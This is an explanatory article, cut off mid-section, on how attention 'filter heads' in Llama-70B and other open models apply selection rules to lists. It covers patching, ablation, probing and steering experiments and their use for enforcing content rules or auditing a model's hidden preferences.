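# Steering and auditing what a language model filters out through the components that select by a rule

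## How a language model selects items, and how researchers intervene

Large language models are computer programs that continue a text one piece at a time. Much of what people ask of them involves picking items from a list by some rule. In a simple case, a prompt lists "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen", asks for the fruit, and ends with "Answer:". The model should continue with "Peach". *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama-70B, a Meta model whose internal numbers anyone can download and inspect, with this prompt and others like it. The model chose the right object in 99.32% of 1,024 such prompts.

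To pick the fruits out of a list, a language model has to apply some version of a yes-or-no test to each item. Programmers call such a test a predicate. If researchers can find where the network holds the predicate, it could be used in two ways. An operator could change it so that the model leaves out items of a certain kind whatever the prompt asks for. A predicate that an operator wants enforced in this way is a content rule. An auditor could read the predicate to look for a hidden preference, which is a tendency to favour or pass over some kind of item although nobody asked for that and the model's answers never mention it. A model that shortlists products or job applicants might have such a preference, and traces of it might turn up in the model's internals. Nobody appears to have published a trial of either use on the components that carry these predicates, so the case for both rests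 on related experiments.

### From tokens to one attention head

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (the expected answer "Ukulele" begins with the token "Uk"). Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and goes up through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Llama-70B. The vector at each position is called the residual stream. It works as a running total, because each layer adds something to it and passes it on:

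h^ℓ = h^(ℓ−1) + m^ℓ + Σⱼ a^(ℓj)

Here h^ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, m^ℓ is the contribution of the layer's feed-forward block, which works on each position separately, and a^(ℓj) is the contribution of attention head j. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus every component's contribution, and researchers can examine what a single component added. A later component can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next.

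Attention heads move information between positions. In the fruit prompt the answer has to come out after the colon, while the word "Peach" sits well back in the text, so something has to fetch it. A head does this with three vectors, each of which it computes from the residual stream with a matrix that training has fixed. The query belongs to the current position and encodes what kind of token to read from. Every position up to and including the current one has a key, which encodes what the token there offers for matching, and a value, which holds what the head will copy if the match is good. The weights that the head gives to the positions are

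softmax(qKᵀ/√d)

where q is the query, K stacks the keys, and d is the number of entries in each query or key. The product qKᵀ is a list of match scores, one per position. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, passes it through one more matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream.

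An example with two dimensions and three of the items shows the arithmetic. The first coordinate stands for "fruit" and the second for "vehicle", although coordinates in real heads don't have such clear meanings. Peach has the key (2, 0), scooter (0, 2) and phone (0, 0). With the query (2, 0), the match scores are 4, 0 and 0. Dividing by √2 gives 2.83, 0 and 0, and exponentiating gives 16.9, 1 and 1. Peach gets 16.9/18.9 of the attention, or about 0.89. The table repeats the calculation for some other queries.

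| Query | Peach | Scooter | Phone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0) | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (0, 2) | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| (4, 0) | 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| (−2, 0) | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The items are the same in every row. Changing the query from (2, 0) to (0, 2) is alone enough to make the head select vehicles instead of fruit, and doubling the query's length concentrates more of the attention on the selected item. The reversed query in the last row is a toy version of the content rule "leave out fruit". It moves attention off the peach and splits it evenly between the other two items. If the keys of peach and scooter were swapped instead, the query (2, 0) would send 0.89 of the attention to the scooter.

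The weights show where a head reads, but not what it copies. If the peach's value vector were zero, the head could put 0.89 of its attention there and copy nothing. Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace how the field came to see this in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Early studies treated attention maps as explanations of what a model does, until Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. Other groups found that some heads with high average attention weights were dispensable. Researchers therefore have to intervene on a head to learn what it contributes.

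### The tools

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run. Activations are the values that a network computes while it processes a prompt, and unlike the weights, they change from prompt to prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such methods to non-experts, illustrates the method with three runs. First, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations. Next, it processes "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". Finally, it processes the Colosseum prompt again with one stored activation pasted in. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient, in that context, to carry the difference between the two prompts. What that difference is depends on the researcher's choice of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation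 patching* that a patch from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would locate activations that carry the language of the prompt, because the landmark stays the same.

A patch that does not change the output is harder to interpret. *PatchLens* takes this to mean that the information was elsewhere, but Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit gives another possible explanation. If component C responds only when A and B both carry the right signal, patching in A alone does nothing, even though the circuit depends on A. Patching A in the opposite direction, from the altered prompt into the original, breaks the answer and so reveals A's role. This second experiment tests whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour, and a component can pass one test and fail the other. Sen Sharma and colleagues also used patching to identify what they call filter heads, attention heads whose query carries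 the predicate.

Researchers ablate a component, or switch it off, to see what the model can no longer do. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, which tends to leave the rest of the network in a less abnormal state. If performance collapses, either the model needed the component on those prompts or the ablation pushed the network into a state it never normally enters. Even a clean result doesn't establish what the component does, since one head can have several unrelated functions. A null result is also weak evidence, because some models have backup heads that become active when the usual head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

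A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. For example, researchers collect the vectors for many items, label each as fruit or not, and fit a direction w so that the score w·h separates the two groups on items held back from the fitting. If the probe succeeds, a simple function can extract the information from the activations, but this doesn't show what the model does with it. The probe may also have learned a property that correlates with the label, such as how common a word is. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend training the same probe on random labels as a control. If it does nearly as well on those, its original accuracy mostly reflects the probe's capacity to fit patterns.

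A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Researchers usually compute the vector v by taking the average activation over examples of the behaviour and subtracting the average over examples without it. They then add v to the residual stream during a run, so that an activation h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers have built such a vector for refusal from prompts that a model refuses and matched prompts that it answers, and moving activations along it changes how readily the model refuses. This shows that the direction has a causal influence on refusal, but not how refusal works, because adding the vector may affect several features at once. Steering is also less targeted than editing a query, because every later component can read the altered residual stream, whereas a new query directly changes only where one attention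 head reads from.

The wider practice of finding such directions and then changing them is called representation engineering. According to Barez and colleagues, Giulianelli and others first showed in 2018 that a trained probe can steer a model's behaviour. The name came later, in October 2023, when *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) described the practice as an emerging area that borrowed from cognitive neuroscience, and applied it to honesty and power-seeking, among other things. Its "top-down" approach starts from a concept and looks for its trace across a whole population of neurons, whereas other researchers try to take the network apart piece by piece. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), splits the work into representation reading, which extracts a direction from contrasting pairs of inputs, and representation control,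 which modifies that direction to get a particular outcome. The split matters because success at reading does not guarantee success at control.

### Present, used, changeable

All the evidence on selection bears on three questions: whether the information is present in the model, whether the model uses it, and whether changing it can change the outcome without changing much else. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

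A model's answers can leave much of the information in its activations unused. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a test of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on clinical vignettes written by physicians, some describing a hazard and some harmless. A linear classifier on the model's activations separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2% of the time. The model's written answers flagged 45.1% of the hazards. The paper reports the difference as a gap of 53 points, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures ranking and the second is a detection rate. Still, a classifier that ranks this well could catch far more than half the hazards with few false alarms, so the model's answers clearly didn't use much of the available information. *Decodable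 but Not Actionable* (2026) found a similar gap for geometric relations, which narrowed but did not close after correcting for the model's preference for particular answer words.

Testing for use means taking the information away. One method, amnesic probing, subtracts from each activation its component along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w

If a state is (3, 1) and the fruit direction is (1, 0), subtracting the state's component along that direction leaves (0, 1), from which this probe can no longer read fruitness. If the model then picks fruit badly, it was probably relying on what the researcher removed, provided the subtraction did not also damage other concepts. If it picks as well as before, there may have been a second copy of the fruit information.

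The direction that best separates two classes can be a poor direction for steering an activation from one class to the other. Suppose the average fruit and the average non-fruit differ by (1, 1), and that within each class the two coordinates vary independently, with the second having four times the variance of the first. The standard formula for the best classifier divides each coordinate's difference by its variance, which gives the direction (1, ¼) and so puts less weight on the noisier coordinate. Adding this direction to an activation mostly moves the first coordinate, but an actual change from non-fruit to fruit would move both equally.

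Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this divergence in three real models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions running from a variance-adjusted classifier to the plain difference of averages, and compared how well each one detected and steered a concept, holding the disturbance to unrelated text constant. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of averages. For truthfulness, however, the difference of averages steered better, and the best probe moved the models' answers only 21 to 64% as far. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of averages, although some directions in between steered better than either in the main experiment.

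Researchers have to choose which layer to intervene at as well as which direction to use. In three models that handle sound and images as well as text, *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that a probe read emotion best at a late layer, while steering worked best somewhat earlier. The paper reports a roughly 26-fold gap in causal effect between the two locations, after controls with random directions. A plausible explanation is that the model has little computation left for a change to affect by the layer where a concept is easiest to read.

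Auditing and steering require different evidence, and a good probe score is not enough for either. An auditor who reads a predicate out of a query has to show that the model selects by it, but need not be able to alter it cleanly. An operator enforcing a content rule might be able to use a poorly understood edit, as long as it keeps the unwanted items out on new prompts and leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged (Barez and colleagues call the latter property specificity).

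## Patching experiments that move a selection rule between prompts

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested whether a selection rule could be moved from one prompt to another in Llama-70B. In one of their examples, the source prompt lists a cherry, a knife, pants and an ambulance, and asks for the fruit. The destination prompt lists a binder, a peach, a watch, a scooter and a phone, and asks for the vehicle. The model would normally answer "Scooter". With the rule from the source prompt patched in, it should answer "Peach". The source prompt doesn't contain that word, so this answer would mean that the patched part carries the rule in a form the model can use.

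### Three runs and a score

In the source run, the model processes the fruit prompt, and the researchers save the query that a head forms at the last token, the colon after "Answer". In the destination run, the model processes the vehicle prompt without changes. In the patched run, it processes the vehicle prompt again, but with the saved fruit query in place of the head's own. The text still asks for a vehicle, and the researchers don't change the items' keys and values. In one head, head 19 of layer 35, the attention moves from the vehicle to the fruit.

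The two prompts share no items, so the model can't succeed by repeating the source answer. The researchers also save the query before the model adds position information to it, so the patch doesn't directly carry over the source prompt's token positions. Some information about order still transfers indirectly.

To measure success, they compare the probabilities that the patched model gives to the items on the destination list:

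c* = argmax P(c), over the items c on the list

A run scores 1 if c* is the item that fits the transplanted predicate and 0 otherwise. The causality score is the average over many runs, so 0.8 means the patch redirected the choice in 80% of them. The researchers also report how much the patch raised the target item's logit, an average of 9.03 in the main experiment. If the other logits had not changed, this rise would have multiplied the target's odds by about 8,000.

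The score compares only the first tokens of the listed items, and the researchers choose lists in which no two items begin with the same token. The model never writes out an answer, so a run could count as a success even if the patched model gives a higher probability to something that isn't on the list. The prompts follow fixed templates, and the scores include only prompts that the model answered correctly without the patch. These limits don't weaken the evidence that a patch can redirect a choice among listed items. But an assistant often names its choices several sentences into a reply, and these experiments don't test whether the patch would still work there.

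### Finding the heads

The researchers first patched one head at a time and recorded how much each patch raised the target's logit. Head 19 in layer 35 raised it by 3.55, and the next strongest head raised it by 1.35. The effect fell below 0.1 within the top twenty heads. A single patch was often too weak to change the answer because the unpatched heads went on selecting vehicles, and backup mechanisms may also have compensated.

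They therefore searched for a set of heads to patch together. Each head gets a switch m, which decides whose query it uses in the patched run:

q = m·q_source + (1 − m)·q_destination

With m = 1 the head gets the fruit query, and with m = 0 it keeps its own. An optimisation procedure sets all the switches jointly on 1,024 examples to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = −logit(target) + average logit of the other items + λ·(number of heads switched on)

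The procedure searches for a set of heads that maximizes the target's lead over the other items, minus a penalty of λ for each head used. The researchers chose λ = 0.02 after a search, so adding a head improves the score only if it widens the target's lead by more than 0.02 logits. A lower penalty let in heads that contributed noise, and a higher one removed heads that the transfer needed.

This procedure selected 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the model's total, mostly in the middle layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues also chose two other sets of 79 heads, one by attention patterns and one by individual patching effects. Both redirected the model's choice less often than the set from the joint search.

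The search selected heads whose queries redirect the choice of object, so a good score on object categories is partly a result of that selection. The same heads' performance on rules not used in the search is more informative.

### How far a rule travels

The table gives causality scores for the four models the researchers studied. In each model, they used object-category prompts such as "find the fruit" to locate the heads, then used those same heads for every other kind of rule. The rows marked "with reminder" are for prompts that first ask the model to recall the relevant facts, for example "Recall the nationality of these people:".

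| Rule | Llama-70B | Gemma-27B | Gemma-9B | Llama-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object category | 0.863 | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.826 |
| Person's profession | 0.836 | 0.770 | 0.828 | 0.756 |
| Person's nationality | 0.504 | 0.305 | – | – |
| Nationality, with reminder | 0.625 | 0.404 | 0.387 | 0.525 |
| Landmark's country | 0.576 | 0.410 | – | – |
| Country, with reminder | 0.670 | 0.455 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
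| Rhymes with a given word | 0.041 | 0.018 | – | – |

Heads that the researchers found using prompts that ask for fruit and furniture can also carry the rule "is this person an actor?", with almost no loss in Llama-70B. Most of the scores come from a single draw of 512 examples, so the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for a score of 0.863 and about 4 for a score of 0.504. The small gap between objects and professions in Llama-70B could therefore be due to chance, but the drop for nationality is far too large to be.

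Without any patch, Llama-70B answered 99.22% of the nationality questions and all of the landmark questions correctly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the drop. Sen Sharma and colleagues think that the items' representations often don't yet contain the relevant fact when the filter heads read them. If the representation of Jet Li doesn't yet include that he is from China, a query for "Chinese" has nothing to match. Consistent with this explanation, the reminder helps by about 10 points in Llama-70B. But the patch still fails in more than a third of the nationality runs, so the model may have another way of selecting by nationality. This matters for auditing because an auditor of a hiring tool would care more about a rule based on nationality than about one based on fruit.

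The patch has practically no effect for rhymes. The heads also attended to the wrong places in examples that asked the model to count letters or put words in alphabetical order. An operator who wanted to exclude items by spelling or sound would have to look for the rule elsewhere in the model.

The length of the list makes little difference to how well the rule transfers. For object categories, the score stays close to 0.8 with eight items on the list, where a random pick would be right one time in eight.

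Changing the language hardly matters either. In Gemma-27B, the researchers took queries from prompts in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai and patched them into prompts in each of the five languages. The 25 scores range from 0.760 (French to English) to 0.852 (English to Thai), with English to English at 0.824. Patching between single-line and bulleted lists gives scores from 0.799 to 0.826. A vector that matched particular words or a particular layout could hardly transfer this well, so the query must hold something closer to the meaning of the category. However, the question came after the list in all of these prompts, and the heads lose most of their influence when it comes first.

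The results are more mixed when the task itself changes. The researchers used six tasks:

- naming the one item that fits
- giving the letter of that item in a multiple-choice list
- naming the first item that fits
- naming the last item that fits
- counting the items that fit
- saying whether any item fits

The researchers first tested whether the heads from one task also work in another. In Llama-70B, the heads from the three naming tasks score at least 0.70 on one another's prompts and on multiple choice. Heads from the multiple-choice task do less well on the other tasks, possibly because picking a letter is simpler. The counting heads partly work on the naming and multiple-choice tasks, but the heads from those tasks fail at counting. Counting may therefore use some of the same components along with others that the researchers haven't found. Patching works poorly for the question of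 whether any item fits, even between prompts from that same task.

Sen Sharma and colleagues then moved the query itself from one task to another. If a "find the fruit" query goes into a prompt that asks how many vehicles there are, the model should count the fruit. These scores are mostly a little lower than those for moving the heads, but queries from the "first" and "last" tasks transfer especially badly, even though the same heads work well within each task. They suspect that those queries mix the predicate with instructions about the task. For example, copying the query for "the last animal" may transfer something of both "animal" and "last".

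The two smaller models also have filter heads, but these transfer less well between tasks. Sen Sharma and colleagues guess that a head in a small model has to perform several functions at once, so its query mixes the predicate with other information. They tested only four models from two families, and they warn that models from other families may filter lists differently. They have released their code, item lists and a script that locates the heads, so others can check this on open models.

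### Is it a rule or an answer?

The heads could produce all these scores without carrying a rule. Suppose the source prompt asks for a fruit and the answer is "plum". The query might represent the plum itself rather than the general test "is this a fruit?". If this query were patched into a prompt with a new list, it would still favour an apple over a watch, because an apple is more like a plum, and the score would look the same.

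To tell the two possibilities apart, Sen Sharma and colleagues used source prompts that ask for a category but list no member of it. With no plum on the list, the query can't contain an answer. The patch still redirected the model in 410 of 512 runs, a score of 0.80. This is good evidence that the query doesn't depend on a particular answer.

But the source prompt still contains the word "fruit", and the query may hold little more than a direction for that category. This is enough for finding fruit, because a head that gives high match scores to fruit and low ones to everything else is applying the predicate. It might not be enough for rules that can't be reduced to a category name, and content rules often have the form "anything except this kind of item". Sen Sharma and colleagues did look at negated questions, logical deduction, arithmetic and finding the odd one out, and in their examples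 the same 79 heads attended to the right items. But these examples are attention plots for individual prompts, and the researchers didn't measure whether a negated rule still works when patched into another prompt.

Another experiment tested whether the keys hold the properties that the rule checks, as they should if the query holds the rule. The researchers patched in the fruit query and then swapped the fruit's key with that of an unrelated item, such as a phone. A phone is neither a fruit nor a vehicle, so only the fruit's key should lead the model to choose it. The model chose the unrelated item in 432 of 552 runs (78.3%). The experiment used only single-token items, which makes the swap simple.

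When the patch failed, the model sometimes picked the item whose position in its list matched the source answer's position in the source list. If the cherry was first in its list, for example, the patched model might choose the binder, which is first in the other list. This probably happens because the filter heads are spread over many layers. Earlier heads may already have retrieved the source answer and its position by the time a later head forms its query, so copying the later query also copies that information.

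To reduce the problem, the researchers wrote several versions of each source prompt, with the answer in a different place in each, and averaged the queries. The predicate is the same in every version, so it remains in the average, while the information about the answer's place largely cancels out. Averaging raised the scores by 7 to 10 points, and the main results include it.

The researchers also patched the last two tokens, "Answer" and the colon, together in case the model had started filtering before it reached the colon. For object categories in Llama-70B, patching only the colon gives 0.819, not much below the 0.863 from patching both tokens.

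The heads' outputs also seem to carry information about both an item and its position. The researchers patched what the heads write to the residual stream, but not their queries, between two prompts that listed the same items in different orders. This raised the logits of both the source answer and whichever item was now in the source answer's old position. Sen Sharma and colleagues call these findings "somewhat inconclusive", partly because later filter heads could be acting on information from earlier ones.

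Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested whether filter heads are a known type of head under another name. They patched the queries of 79 heads of each of several known types in the same way. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, scored 0, as did random heads. Function-vector heads, which encode a task that the prompt demonstrates with examples, scored 0.002. Concept heads, which copy the meaning of a word that spans several tokens, scored 0.080. Only 7 filter heads are also function-vector heads, and only one is a concept head. The near-zero score for function-vector heads shows that their queries don't carry the predicate, but these heads could still help with the task in some other way.

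### Adding rules together

If a predicate is a vector, researchers can add it to another predicate. Sen Sharma and colleagues added the query for "find the fruit" to the query for "find the vehicle" and patched the sum into a prompt that asked for a third kind of thing. Exactly one item on that prompt's list was a fruit or a vehicle, and the model chose it in 334 of 512 runs (0.65).

The formula for attention explains why a sum should behave like "or":

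(q₁ + q₂)·k = q₁·k + q₂·k

An item gets a high match score if it fits either rule. In the earlier example with two dimensions, adding the fruit query (2, 0) to the vehicle query (0, 2) gives (2, 2). Peach and scooter then each get 0.49 of the attention, and phone gets 0.03. An item that fitted both rules would score higher, so the sum isn't a strict "or". Nothing is both a fruit and a vehicle, so this experiment couldn't show the difference.

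A score of 0.65 is worse than 0.863 for a single rule, but the model had never received the combined instruction in words. The result matters for content rules because an operator would usually want to combine a rule with the user's request. For example, someone who asks for a snack should still get one, but without nuts. Replacing the query erases the user's request, and adding a second query widens the selection when the operator wants to narrow it. Subtracting the query for the unwanted kind of item seems the natural thing to try, but the experiment tested only addition.

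### Using only part of each head

Even a whole head may be more than the transfer needs. A match score depends on the product of the matrix that makes queries and the matrix that makes keys. Leaving position information aside, a standard method called singular value decomposition breaks this product into simple parts:

score = Σᵢ σᵢ (h_q·uᵢ)(vᵢ·h_k)

Here h_q is the state at the last token and h_k is the state at an item. Part i multiplies the amount of the direction uᵢ in h_q by the amount of vᵢ in h_k and weights the product by σᵢ. The score is the sum of these terms, so researchers can take h_q·uᵢ from the source prompt for some parts and keep the destination prompt's values for the others.

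Sen Sharma and colleagues learned a mask over these parts, much as they had done for whole heads. Patching the selected parts in all heads scored only 0.627 for object categories and 0.420 for professions. Leaving out the heads from layer 52 upwards raised the scores to 0.811 and 0.773. Patching only the selected parts of the filter heads gave 0.766 and 0.752. None of these experiments used the averaging that improved the main results.

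A limited part of each filter head's query carries much of the information needed to transfer the selection rule. This is encouraging for making clean edits, since changing fewer directions leaves more of the head intact. But the result doesn't show what the remaining directions do, or that a smaller patch would cause fewer side effects.

### Using the query as a probe

The matching between queries and keys can also classify items outside a list. To find out whether an activation h represents an animal, a vehicle or something else, the researchers write a filtering prompt for each class ("find the animal", "find the vehicle") and save the query from one filter head. They then turn h into a key with that head's own matrix W_K and choose the class whose query matches it best:

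ŷ = argmax (q_class · W_K h), over the classes

An ordinary probe needs labelled examples to fit its direction. Here the model computes the direction when it processes the prompt, so no training is needed. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this with head 19 of layer 35 on 238 objects from 16 classes and reported strong classification performance. For comparison, they used the model's output vectors for the class names as probes.

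The formula always picks one of the classes it is given, so it would call a binder a fruit or a vehicle if those were the only choices. The user also has to name the classes beforehand, which is a drawback for an auditor looking for a preference that nobody has described. Like any probe, the formula can't show whether the model uses the information.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also illustrate the idea on running text. They split a passage into sentences, add "Which of the above statements are false?" and plot where the filter heads attend from the last token. One passage credits the astronomer Carl Sagan with *The God Delusion*, and another describes *E.T.* as a romantic comedy by Christopher Nolan. The heads attend mostly to the last token of the false sentences. They reason that the model has to read a whole statement before it can judge whether it is true. The heads respond similarly to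 negative sentences in reviews, such as a complaint about a keyboard's battery life.

These are a few chosen examples, with no detection rate or count of false alarms, and the errors are easy for a large model to spot. Because the added question specifies what to look for, the plots show at most which sentences the model would pick if asked. They don't show whether this approach could find a falsehood that the model would not disclose.

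### Other heads that select

Researchers had found selecting heads in large models before. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. They measured how much each component adds directly to the logit of the correct letter. Forty-five components, 32 of them attention heads, accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. Some of these heads were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the label of the right answer (A, B, C or D) and raise that letter's logit.

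The queries of these heads seem to encode something simpler than a predicate. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting the heads' performance. The keys for the four letters form the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points towards the corner for the correct answer. By then, other heads have gathered information from the text of the correct answer, so the correct-letter head only has to find the matching label. Its query encodes something like "the third label", whereas a filter head's query encodes "fruit".

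Even "the third label" was only partly right, though it looked like a complete explanation on ordinary prompts. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With numbers as labels, the heads didn't seem to contribute at all, though Chinchilla did badly on those questions anyway. Filter heads have passed more varied tests, including changes of language, but they too might look different outside the usual templates.

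*The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) describes heads with a confusingly similar name, "Bloom filter" heads, in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small, older models. These heads test whether a token has already appeared in the text. Such a head could detect that the word "peach" has come up before, but not that a peach is a fruit.

Recent work on heads that retrieve by meaning is closer to the subject. In the example that Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, use, the answer to a question is a person called Yuki, and the clue in the text is the Eiffel Tower. A useful head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki". Earlier methods looked for heads that attend to the same word that the model then produces, so they would miss it. Gema and colleagues score each head by what it writes:

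φ = u·(α W_O v)

Here α is the head's attention to a position, v is the value there, W_O is the matrix that turns the value into an output, and u is the direction that raises the answer's logit. In the paper's illustration, one head gives the tower 0.30 of its attention but writes nothing that raises the answer's logit, so φ is about 0. Another gives it only 0.08 but has a φ of 1.3. The final score compares the contributions from the relevant passage with those from the rest of the text.

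The method was tested on six models from three families by replacing the queries of the top-scoring heads with average ones. In Qwen3-8B, doing this to 50 heads reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000. Doing the same to the 50 heads chosen by the best earlier method reduced it only to 0.292. After the first replacement, the model could still recall facts and do arithmetic, so those heads matter for retrieval in particular.

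Attention alone was still somewhat useful. Gema and colleagues also tried a version of their score that used only attention but made the same comparison between passages. This version reduced the overlap to 0.148 in Qwen3-8B, and in Gemma-3-27B it found more damaging heads than the full score did.

Sen Sharma and colleagues chose their filter heads by their effect on the model's answer, so the main transfer results don't depend on attention patterns being meaningful. The plots of false statements do depend on that, because they show only where the heads read. The probe also uses only the match between queries and keys, not what the head would write.

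The heads that researchers identify also depend on how they score them. In Qwen3-8B, only 2 of the top 10 heads by Gema and colleagues' score were also in the top 10 by activation patching, and in Gemma-3-12B only 3 were. Removing the high-scoring heads together still destroyed retrieval. The 79 filter heads are likewise a set that one search procedure found to work together, and a different search could find another set that performs much of the same function.

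## Ablations and controls that test whether the heads hold the rule

Copying a "find the fruit" query into another prompt makes Llama-70B pick the fruit, so the query is enough to redirect the choice. But the model might also have other ways of selecting, in which case editing the filter heads could leave an unwanted rule in force, and auditing them could miss it. Sen Sharma and colleagues switched the heads off to find out how far the model depends on them.

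### Switching off the filter heads

The researchers switched off heads by making them attend, at the last token, only to the marker that opens every text, which carries no information about the list. They did this instead of setting the heads' outputs to zero. They used 512 prompts that the intact model answers correctly, so accuracy starts at 100%. For each task, they switched off the heads their search had found for that task and compared the result with switching off random heads.

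| Task | Heads switched off | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the one item that fits | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Give its letter (multiple choice) | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first item that fits | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last item that fits | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the items that fit | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether any item fits | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

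Without its filter heads, the model can hardly select at all. Its score of 22.5% on a list of five items is about what guessing would give. Its multiple-choice score is far below the one in six expected from guessing among six options, so the ablation probably does more there than remove the rule. The model may no longer favour any sensible letter.

Switching off random heads is a fairly weak control, because they come from all over the network while filter heads cluster in the middle layers. Function-vector heads, which encode a task from examples, are a stronger control because they cluster in the same layers as filter heads. Switching off 79 function-vector heads leaves accuracy at 88.3%, which shows that disrupting this many middle-layer heads doesn't by itself break selection.

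The last row of the table matters most for content rules. A content check usually tests whether a text contains anything of a forbidden kind, and "Do you see a kitchen appliance in the list above?" has the same form. The model still gets 98.6% of these questions right without the 21 heads. But patching those heads had also failed to redirect the answers, so the search may have picked the wrong heads for this task. The model can answer such questions (it got 91% right before any intervention), but nobody has found which components carry the rule when it does.

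### When the question comes before the list

All these prompts put the list before the question. Sen Sharma and colleagues also tried the reverse order, for example "Which object from the following list is a music instrument?" followed by the list. Llama-70B picks the right object 99.32% of the time in either order. But patching the filter heads has almost no effect when both the source and the destination prompt put the question first.

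A likely reason is that a language model reads from left to right, so the representation of each token can draw only on what came before it. If the list comes first, the representation of "peach" can't include the answer to a question that comes later. If the question comes first, the model can test each item as it reads it and store the result in the item's representation as a match flag. At the end of the prompt, the model then only has to find the flagged item.

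An ablation tested this by removing the flags. It replaced each item's representation, at every layer, with the representation of the same word in a neutral text containing no request. Accuracy fell to 46.09% with the question first but stayed at 96.06% with the question last, so the replacement does little damage of its own. Because 46.09% is still well above guessing, some of the selection must survive without the flags.

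They also moved the flag to a different item. Suppose the question asks for the vehicle and is followed by a list containing a peach, a scooter and a scarf. The researchers would take the scarf's representation from a run that asked for clothing, so that it carries a flag, and the other items' representations from runs in which those items didn't match. They would also patch in the state of the last two tokens, at a single layer, from a run that asked for the fruit. The scooter then matches the question in the text, the peach matches the question from the run that supplied the last two tokens, and only the scarf has a flag. When the last tokens were patched at an early layer, the model consistently favoured the flagged item. When the question came after the list, moving the flags made almost no difference.

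This is strong evidence that the model uses information stored with the items. However, the paper reports average scores for each item across layers but no success rate. The researchers also replaced the items' whole representations, so they haven't isolated the flag as a direction that an operator could edit or an auditor could read.

The model doesn't simply switch from one method to the other. In Llama-70B, queries taken from question-first prompts still redirect the choice in question-last prompts with a causality score of 0.398, so they hold at least a weak version of the predicate. The results for Gemma-27B cover all four combinations:

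| Query taken from a prompt with | Patched into question last | Patched into question first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question last | 0.824 | 0.412 |
| Question first | 0.190 | 0.055 |

The score of 0.412 suggests that a query from a question-last prompt can sometimes overrule flags that the model has already set.

A head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 seems to read similar marks. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) broke its match scores down into labelled features, which are directions in the model's activations that seem to have a recognisable meaning. In multiple-choice questions, the head matches a feature for being about to answer with a feature for the correct answer. On other texts it matches different features of the same general kind, where the keys mark some content as relevant and the query indicates that the model is preparing to repeat it. The researchers checked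 only a handful of examples and say they don't yet have a precise description of what the head does.

Nobody has tested this in a deployed assistant, so what follows is inference. Operators usually put standing rules in a system prompt, which comes before any list the user pastes in. The model could then flag the forbidden items as it reads them, and editing the filter heads' queries at the end would have only a limited effect. If the user's request comes after the list, the model might apply the operator's rule through flags and the user's rule through filter heads. A hidden preference from training would also be available before the list begins, so an auditor who examined only the final queries could miss it and would do better to examine the items' representations too.

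### Four tests that can disagree

Filter heads pass both a removal test and a transfer test when the question comes last. Other heads that look important can pass the removal test but fail the transfer test. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) ran four tests on attention heads in three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons between numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with 25 items of each kind.

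The first test is whether the heads are necessary. Quirke set each head's output to zero at every token and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell. A set of heads passed if zeroing it hurt performance on one kind of prompt more than on any other. Counting factual questions as a sixth kind, there were 18 combinations of model and prompt type. In 13 of them, zeroing a set of five heads clearly hurt that type most.

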